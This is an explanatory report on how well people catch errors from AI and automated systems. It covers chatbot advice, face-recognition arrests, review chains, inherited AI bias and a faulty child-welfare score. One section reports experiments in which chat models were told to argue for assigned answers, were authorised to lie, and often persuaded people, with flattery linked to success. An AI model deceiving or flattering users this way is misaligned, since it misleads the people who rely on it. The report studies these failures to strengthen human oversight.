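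Whether human oversight improves overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI fails. In this experiment, participants were 8.5 points less accurate than the AI when it was working well and 58 points more accurate when it had failed completely. On accuracy alone, their involvement would help overall only if complete failures made up more than about 13% of cases. Few hospitals would keep a system that failed that often. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad and uses results from a laboratory where many of the participants were students, so it does not justify removing doctors. It does suggest that having a doctor check every recommendation is an inefficient and not very sensitive way to detect a rare breakdown, since only six of 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted.

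Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share the job. An individual doctor sees one patient at a time, but an organisation can track a system's output across thousands of patients and notice, for instance, that it has suddenly begun to call far more hearts abnormal. This monitoring only catches errors that change the totals. In the last block of the experiment, the AI called five of the ten hearts abnormal, which was the right number, but it was wrong about all ten.

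## Chat assistants that are wrong every time

The participants in the heart-sound experiment never learned the correct diagnoses, and few noticed that the system had stopped working. Feedback after each recording might have alerted them. A chat assistant's errors could be harder to notice than a classifier's, because the assistant can argue for a wrong answer and respond to doubts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to discount a consistently wrong chat assistant, and whether they need feedback to do so.

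### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Each question had two possible answers, and the wrong one was often tempting. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it also moves forward). Participants got about half the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

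They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments this was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and authorised it to lie. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time (the "helpful" assistant), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful"). On the fifth question, which measured the effect of this record, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's first answer.

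Persuasion succeeded if the participant ended up choosing the assistant's answer. Some people would switch anyway, because they were only guessing the first time, so Jones and colleagues compared the success rate with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) / 2

Here *c* is the person's initial confidence, written as a fraction. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no confidence switches half the time. In Experiment 1, the final question was one the participant felt especially unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, so the baseline is about 40%. This figure is theoretical because nobody answered the questions twice without advice.

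### When people see the right answer

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the final question, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of participants, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. The assistant's record made a difference, but even after four errors in a row, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people more often than would be expected by chance.

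Participants' learning is clearer in the earlier questions. In conversations where the unhelpful assistant disagreed with the participant, its success fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. It rose again on the final question, probably because participants were much less sure of their own answer. People seem to give less weight to an assistant's bad record when they feel unsure, which is when they are most likely to ask for advice.

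Participants were more sceptical of the unhelpful assistant in their ratings than in their behaviour. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful assistant. They could not tell whether the unhelpful assistant's errors were mistakes or deliberate deception, and rated the two about equally likely.

An assistant's good record made its errors harder to catch. In every group, the assistant's final answer was wrong for about half the participants. When the helpful assistant argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 23 of 24 people, all of whom had started with the right one. Guo and colleagues would not count these errors as overreliance, since the assistant's record gave people good reason to follow it.

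### When they don't

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. Four wrong answers in a row now had no detectable effect on persuasion. The helpful assistant persuaded 90% of participants on the final question, the mixed one 88% and the unhelpful one 89%.

When the assistant disagreed with participants in the first conversation, it persuaded 88% of them if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. But resisting a false claim did not make them warier of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

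The design also meant that participants could not tell the helpful assistant from the unhelpful one by how often it disagreed with them. For the first four questions, the researchers picked two that the participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two that the participant had answered confidently and wrongly. The helpful assistant agreed with the right answers and disputed the wrong ones, while the unhelpful assistant did the reverse, so both agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In the heart-sound experiment, people could at least have noticed that they disagreed with the system more and more.

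Earlier studies of human advisers found that people can learn without feedback, partly by checking whether an adviser agrees with what they already believe. Jones and colleagues deliberately prevented this check, but it would not have helped much with these questions anyway. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On a random selection of such questions, a perfect assistant would disagree with them 45% of the time and an always-wrong one 55%, a difference nobody could detect in five conversations. In a field where someone's confident answers are right 95% of the time, an always-wrong assistant would disagree with nearly all of them, and the person would notice immediately. The result therefore applies best to people asking about things they don't know well.

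### Conversations and bare hints

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so differences between their participants could explain some of the contrast between them. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Half of the students saw a static hint instead of having a conversation. The hint was a single line stating which answer was supposedly correct. The final question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was about 3%.

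The table shows the share of participants who gave up their right answer.

| | After four right answers from the assistant | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The paper's abstract gives the four conversation figures, 67% and 21% with feedback and 38% and 48% without, but doesn't say that they all come from this experiment. The figures are lower than in Experiments 1 and 2 because participants were defending an answer they felt sure of. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong appears more persuasive than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%), but with 97 people in those two groups, the difference could easily be chance.

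Everyone started with the right answer and the final advice was always wrong, so the catch rate is 100% minus each figure. In conversations, feedback raised the catch rate for the unhelpful assistant from 52% to 79%. For the helpful assistant, the catch rate was 62% without feedback and 33% with it. Feedback evidently taught people the assistant's overall record, which they applied to the next answer, rather than making them better at spotting a bad argument. Feedback may therefore lower the catch rate when the adviser is usually right.

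Conversation was much more persuasive than a hint, succeeding 42% of the time overall compared with 17%. But on the study's main measure, the assistant's record had a similar effect in both formats, which suggests that people treated past accuracy as a simple cue rather than developing a relationship with the assistant. What made the conversations persuasive is less clear. Across the four experiments, assistants that flattered participants in the opening message tended to succeed more often, although the experiments did not randomise flattery. Participants who reported having studied a subject more were no better at resisting.

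### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. According to the abstract, people trusted the model more than the human advisers (83% versus 65%). Those figures cover all five questions, including ones where the adviser agreed with the participant, so they overstate how often people changed their minds.

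The final question gives a cleaner comparison because the adviser always disagreed. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. But these advisers were strangers with no special knowledge who argued for randomly assigned positions. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. A doctor or a knowledgeable friend might well have gained more from a good record.

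People also trusted the model from the start. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 90% after it had given four right answers, but the increase wasn't significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems begins high and is "lost rather than gained". The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the model was right in most of the first disagreements but only about half of the final ones. An exploratory analysis that allowed for this found a larger gain, from 74% to 90%, though the model still persuaded most of those it disagreed with at first.

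### How far this applies to ordinary chatbots

Commercial assistants aren't usually instructed to deceive their users, as these were. The instruction may have made the advice unusually persuasive, or it may have made the model defend positions it could not defend well. Assistants arguing for a false answer conceded in 8% of conversations, and almost half of those concessions involved one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. An assistant that is wrong by accident might concede sooner when someone objects, or it might argue more convincingly.

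The percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. The 89% in Experiment 2 comes from questions participants felt unsure about, and the 48% in Experiment 3 from those they felt surest about, so neither shows how often people believe a bad chatbot in general. The difference between feedback and no feedback is more robust, since it appeared with both kinds of question, but Jones and colleagues tested it only on students at one American university. The students earned nothing for accuracy, and each had five interactions in a single session.

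### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues made participants choose one of two answers. Outside an experiment, people can often decline to answer, which protects them from acting on a guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still suspend judgment when an AI offers them an answer.

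In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated version of *Momo*. They could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also get answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a fairly weak language model that got nearly all the questions wrong. In Experiments 1a to 3 they had to ask for its answer, and in Experiment 4 the answer appeared automatically. In Experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

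| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b | no | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2 | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

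Accuracy alone understates the change. In the unpaid half of Experiment 4, wrong answers rose roughly 53 points, from about 38% of all answers to 92%. About 20 of those points correspond to a fall in right answers, and the other 33 to a fall in "I don't know" answers. Accuracy misses the second shift because it counts both "I don't know" and wrong answers as not right.

Experiment 2 also measured confidence. Without the AI, unpaid participants had an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the answers right, so on average their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With the AI, their confidence was 76 and their accuracy was 10%.

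Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. In the experiments where participants had to request advice, those with money at stake requested it less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Experiment 2 and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3. In Experiment 4, pay doubled the accuracy of people who saw the AI's answers and made them more willing to decline to answer. But they still answered far too often. When rewards and penalties are equal, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% sure. Based on the table's figures, paid participants in Experiment 4 lost an average of about 4 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 39 cents with it.

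### What rigged questions can show

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions about details too minor to appear in much online text, which made the model likely to invent an answer. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show how well people generally do with a chatbot. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, it answered five of the six correctly by their standard. Someone who copied those answers would have scored about three times as high as the people working alone.

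The marking also probably exaggerates the fall in accuracy. One question asks what vehicle a character drives, and the answer key accepts "a car", so a vague guess would get credit while copying the model's specific but wrong "Fiat 500" apparently would not. The key also accepts two of the 18 model answers that the researchers recorded to show participants, a green turtle and a white football uniform. So copying every answer would score about 11%, close to what the unpaid participants with AI scored, which suggests that they caught almost none of the errors. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the answer key.

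Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, participants who followed it can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. That is too strong, since participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong. They received no feedback, and they could hardly work out the colour of a turtle by reasoning. Someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia in everyday use would have had a fair reason to follow this one.

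In the experiments, people treated a plausible answer as knowledge when they had no way to check it. Marcoccia and colleagues say it remains untested whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much with an adviser that is usually right. With such an adviser, the decline would mostly be a good thing.

### Puzzles that people could check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven logic puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an intuitive answer that is wrong, and each contains everything needed to check an answer. Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

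In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, even though they had all the information they needed to catch the error. Access to the assistant also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

People with the assistant got 31.5% of puzzles right when it was wrong and 71.0% when it was right, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. People without it got 45.8% right. Because the researchers randomised which puzzles the assistant got wrong, the break-even formula applies and gives an AI accuracy of 36%. If the assistant were right half the time, people would average about 51%, better than without it.

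Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but in this case it did not make people worse off overall. The participants found the puzzles hard, and the assistant's wrong answers were intuitive errors that many of them would have made anyway. Adopting its answers still hurt their performance on the puzzles it got wrong.

A later experiment with 450 people combined pay for right answers with immediate feedback on each answer. Among people who consulted the assistant, the share who rejected its wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all its advice. Feedback could show them that the assistant was unreliable but not which of its next answers would be wrong, so the improvement suggests that they were checking the puzzles more carefully.

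This experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. The group given both caught more errors, with 46% accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice, compared with 31% for the others. But the gap was larger on an unassisted puzzle, at 64% compared with 42%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group given both and 12 points in the others. Each participant answered only one unassisted puzzle, so these baselines are imprecise, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm.

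### Why feedback is often missing

In Experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues, participants received an authoritative correction within moments of every answer. Few people who ask a chatbot for advice get anything similar, and they have difficulty noticing errors themselves when the subject is unfamiliar. It may take years to find out that advice about diet, careers or investments was wrong, and by then the person may have forgotten where it came from.

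The outcome can also be ambiguous. If someone uses an assistant to rewrite a job application and gets no interview, the advice may have been bad, or another candidate may have been stronger. The person usually doesn't find out what would have happened with different advice. Many personal, political and historical questions never get a decisive answer.

People could test an assistant on questions whose answers they know. This would expose an assistant that is wrong every time, but it is less useful when reliability varies by subject, because good answers in a person's own field are weak evidence of how well the assistant answers in fields they can't judge. When people get feedback on an adviser's answers, they can learn how to interpret its confidence scores as well as how far to trust it overall.

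Feedback can also arrive too late to help. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may discover the mistake only after the real deadline has passed, and may not need to ask again for years.

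## Wrong face matches in police investigations

In most of the experiments described so far, each person decided alone. A police investigation involves several people, and any of them could in principle stop an error that began with face recognition software.

The software compares a photo of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database of named faces and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones. If the list contains 20 different people, at least 19 are wrong, and all 20 are wrong if the person in the photo isn't in the database. As the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, points out, the software is designed to find similar faces, so when it is wrong it often picks out innocent people who look like the suspect. A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but also more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles them.

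An analyst or investigator usually runs the search and passes a promising candidate to a detective. The detective compares the candidate's photos with images of the crime and may show a witness a line-up that includes the candidate. The detective then asks a judge for a warrant, and officers make the arrest.

A face search undermines a later line-up as an independent check on the match. A fair line-up relies on an innocent suspect looking no more like the culprit than the other people in it do. After a face search, the suspect is there because a computer picked their face from a huge number for its resemblance to the culprit, so an honest witness with a fairly good memory could easily choose the wrong person.

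### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Much of the account below comes from her federal lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The city denies her allegations.

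The case began with a woman who used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo, working on a similar case, ran the photo on a fake ID through face recognition software, which returned one of Lipps's social media photos as a possible lead. The ID photo was a poor starting point because a fake ID may show somebody other than its user, so even a perfect match would have established only whose face was on the card. A search with the surveillance images would at least have used the face of the woman in the bank.

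West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had searched the surveillance photos as well, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). West Fargo's detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photo, and Lipps became a suspect, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The detective was reviewing the same kind of evidence as the software, and already knew which person it had suggested. Lipps says that she and the woman in the video differed in build, facial features and tattoos. Build and tattoos would have been especially useful to compare because a face search ignores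 them.

The detective asked for an arrest warrant, but Lipps alleges that he had not investigated thoroughly enough to justify one. Bank records later showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and her lawyers told KQ2 that these records appeared to have been readily available. If the detective had obtained them before requesting the warrant, the case against her would probably have ended. A judge reviewing a warrant application cannot easily fill such a gap, because the application contains only what the detective has found.

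Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025, while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She stayed in a Tennessee jail until October, partly because the authorities there were dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. In North Dakota, she could not pay a $100,000 bond. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer had produced the bank records, and by then she had lost her home and her car. By her account, which A&E Crime + Investigation repeats, presenting the records took five minutes of conversation with a detective.

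In March 2026, Zibolski apologised for the damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps. He also temporarily banned his officers from using other departments' face recognition. His interim successor has since said the initial investigation "could have been more complete". Lipps is suing for $10 million. As of December 2, 2026, the city was asking a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

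### Leads that became proof

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Osorio alleges that a detective relied on a face match alone, although department policy allowed officers to treat matches only as leads. Checking where he had been that day would have cleared him before the arrest.

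In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge refused the detective immunity for now and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so nobody has yet established what the detective did.

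The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a case in which two men assaulted a security guard in Pagedale, Missouri. A transit police detective ran a poor-quality image through a face recognition program, and police arrested Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent ties to the crime scene and no history of violence. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, he could not post a $75,000 cash bond and needed more than two years to clear his name. The detective could have prevented this error by deciding that the image was too poor to search. Police had another chance to catch it when the search returned a man with no other apparent connection to the crime.

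These cases seem to fit a pattern. The Post found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match with no other evidence (reported in Fortune, 2025). In most of these cases, officers also failed to gather basic information such as alibis and ignored contrary evidence, including DNA.

It is much harder to say how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen known cases in recent years. The Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used the technology, but dividing the first number by the second would not give a meaningful rate, because the known cases come from all over the country and the records cover only some departments. The Post also found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the search, according to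 Biometric Update, a trade publication. Defendants who don't know that their case began with a face match can't challenge the match, so some wrongful arrests will never be counted.

### The case for the tool

Police and vendors reply that the software only supplies leads. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, a response to the Post's investigation, argued that the fault lies with police, who legally need probable cause and corroborating evidence before they arrest anyone. The cases above largely support this argument. An alibi check would have cleared both Lipps and Osorio, and even a flawless algorithm could have led to Lipps's arrest, because the investigator searched for the face on a fake ID.

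Face recognition is also useful to a detective who has a clear picture of a thief but no name, and who may otherwise have nowhere to start. If officers always looked for independent evidence, a wrong lead would waste a few hours of their time and do very little harm to the innocent person.

Measuring the benefit would require comparing the number of culprits whom police would have missed without a search with the number of innocent people who came under suspicion. The number of arrests that follow a match is a poor substitute, because a wrongful arrest counts as a success until somebody disproves it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests the algorithms, but such tests can't show how often a detective will notice that a candidate is wrong. According to the summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, the Post's reporters say there has been no scientific testing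 of how reliable these tools are, which is too sweeping if they mean the algorithms.

The argument that police are to blame also depends on officers checking leads properly, but the Post found many departments that did not. A vendor that knows customers often skip these checks can't assess its product's safety as if customers always did them.

### Why several checks can be worth little more than one

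Suppose three reviewers check each match in turn, and each catches 70% of the wrong ones. If their errors are unrelated, 30% of wrong matches get past the first reviewer, 9% past the second and 2.7% past the third. Most systems with several layers of review are based on this reassuring calculation.

Now suppose the second and third reviewers see the earlier conclusion and, because of it, catch only 20% of the errors that reach them. The share that gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 19.2%, about seven times as high. The two extra reviewers together catch about a third of the errors the first one missed.

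Keeping the reviewers apart solves only part of the problem, because some wrong matches are harder to catch than others. Suppose half are easy and half are close lookalikes, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the lookalikes. Each reviewer still catches 70% on average, but the errors the first reviewer misses are mostly lookalikes, which the second reviewer will probably miss too.

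| Wrong matches that get past | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers whose errors are unrelated | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| Reviewers who work apart, with half the wrong matches close lookalikes | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| Later reviewers who see the earlier conclusion | 30% | 24% | 19.2% |

These catch rates are all invented, but the second row probably describes face recognition better than the first, because the software picks faces that resemble the one being searched. Real investigations can have both problems. In the Lipps case, the detective knew what the software had suggested and was judging the same resemblance it had used.

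Checking a different kind of evidence helps much more. If one person compares the faces and another checks where the candidate was at the time of the crime, the second person's errors depend little on how alike the faces look. If each again catches 70% of wrong matches, only 9% get through, less than half the share that gets past three people who compare the same faces and know each other's conclusions.

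### Errors that outlast the advice

One remedy is to hide the software's match from the second reviewer. This removes the direct influence of the advice, but a reviewer who has worked with a biased system may keep making its errors even without seeing its output.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants classified tissue images as affected or unaffected by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI classified every mixture correctly except images with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong. Anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

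In the first experiment, with 169 students, the AI was wrong on ten of the 60 images. Participants who saw its advice misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 images that everyone classified without the AI. In the third, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it.

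| Errors on the kind of image the AI got wrong | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, removing the AI halved the errors, but they were still more than three times as common as among people who had never had its help. In Experiment 3, removing the AI barely reduced them. Doing the task well by themselves first did not protect people from adopting the AI's error once it began to advise them. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the advice. Individual results varied widely, which suggests that some people copied the error almost every time and others hardly ever did.

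Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. Participants may have learned the AI's mistaken rule, or they may have stopped examining the images and needed time to start again. Answers to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells favour the first explanation. These images had no right answer, and the AI had never classified them. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI gave the answer that fit its mistaken rule for an average of 2.9 of these five images, compared with 2.2 for people who had not used it.

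The paper calls this a long-term influence, which goes beyond the evidence because people worked without the AI right after using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) replicated the effect with 243 new participants. Once the AI was off, those who had used it without a warning made errors on 24% of the critical images, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The replication is useful, but it comes from the same researchers and uses the same task. The researchers also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' own decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions.

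A bias can also grow as it passes between people and machines. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

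The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt towards sadness, it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labelled every group sad. If the faces don't help a model predict the answer, it will be right most often by always giving the more common one.

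Another 50 people then worked with the biased classifier. For each group of faces, they answered before seeing the classifier's answer and could then change theirs, so their first answers show what they had already learned. The share of "more sad" answers was 49.9% before they worked with the classifier, and it rose from 50.7% in the first block with it to 61.4% in the last. People who saw answers from other humans showed no such drift. The label also mattered, since the share reached only 55.3% among people who believed the classifier was a human.

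In a separate task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points shifted people's own estimates by only about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People therefore seem to learn from an algorithm's advice whether or not it is accurate, and good advice can improve their unaided judgment. Participants also reported that the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the two effects were equally large.

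Glickman and Sharot replicated several of these results in follow-up experiments. They call the process a feedback loop, but their main experiment followed it only once, from people to a machine and back to people. They did not train a second classifier on the newly biased answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models' forecasting biases with those of human forecasters and found a correlation across question types of 0.87 before the release of ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. The correlation should have stayed high if forecasters had been absorbing the models'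 biases. However, the kinds of question people were forecasting may also have changed, so the drop is weak evidence that forecasters were not absorbing them.

None of these experiments involved police, but they suggest that two officers who have used the same software for years could both learn to make some of its errors, even if each examines a case alone.

### Two people under Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act tries to prevent this kind of failure by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, which includes searching recorded images for a face, the article also prohibits acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

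The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, so a member state could exempt its police. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

A warning alone may do little while the AI's advice is on the screen. In their 2026 experiment, Vicente and Matute told some participants that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. With the AI switched on, warned participants made errors on 32% of the critical images, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for people without the AI. After the AI was switched off, the warned group's errors fell to 15%, compared with 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute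 conclude that the warning helped at that stage, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with 198 people, the same warning did reduce errors overall.

The two-person requirement is stronger, but its effect depends heavily on what "separately" means. Under the invented figures above, 24% of wrong matches get through if the second officer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match. If the officers work apart but compare the same two faces, 15% get through. Both arrangements put two names on the form, and working apart on the same two faces might well satisfy the wording of the law.

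Two people who look at the same match can catch a careless mistake, such as a candidate of obviously the wrong age, but they are much less likely to catch a convincing lookalike. To make the rule more effective, the second person could compare the crime image with several similar faces without knowing which one the software ranked first. Better still, that person could check where the candidate was at the time of the crime instead of comparing faces.

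## A faulty child-welfare score and a sepsis alert with many false alarms

For more than a year, a technical fault showed child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the wrong risk scores, yet their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The staff had evidence that the software lacked, because they knew what the caller had alleged. In hospitals, most automated warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are false alarms. The physicians described earlier often followed wrong advice, but staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore the true warnings too.

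### A score from 1 to 20

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending a social worker to investigate. Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help with this decision. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) write that the tool's first version had two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years of being screened in. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years of being screened out. Both used county records such as earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public benefits.

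Both models gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the case. A foster-care score of 18 or more also produced a flag that made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could overrule it.

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the models with information. Some returned zeros where the records held other values, so a model could score a family with several earlier cases as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far too low.

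### What workers did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for calls from August 2016 to December 2017 and compared them with the scores staff had seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate. If workers had followed only the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not it was correct.

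| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |
| All cases with a mandatory flag on screen | 66% |
| Cases with a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |

Workers were about twice as likely to investigate when a middling score should have been higher. The outcomes suggest that they were right to do so. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. When a family should have had a mandatory flag, workers investigated at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

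They were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with correct scores. They overruled 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags, but still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the data in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, this time adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They again found that workers avoided being misled by low scores. But the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged cases as for comparable cases without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This hints at automation bias, although there were only 41 such cases and the result missed the researchers' strict threshold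 for statistical significance.

### What the workers knew

The allegation was the most obvious information that the workers had and the tool lacked. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that the score would not account for a report that a father had killed the mother in front of the children. The researchers also watched a caseworker who saw no point in investigating a family with a score of 20, the highest possible, because the child was already in custody. In another case, the caseworker decided to overrule the tool's recommendation not to investigate a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine.

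Workers could also open the county's records themselves, which the fault had not changed. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. According to Cheng and colleagues, caseworkers assessed each case and recommended a decision before they ran the tool, and a supervisor then reviewed the whole report. They had much more to base a decision on than the participants in the heart-sound experiment did.

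De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing a score with no explanation may even have helped. If the screen had listed the family's history, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

### What the comparison can't establish

A worker who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because families whose scores were too low had more worrying records, which the worker could read. The data therefore don't show that workers recognised the wrong scores. There is no sign that anyone at the hotline realised the tool was broken, although the fault lasted well over a year.

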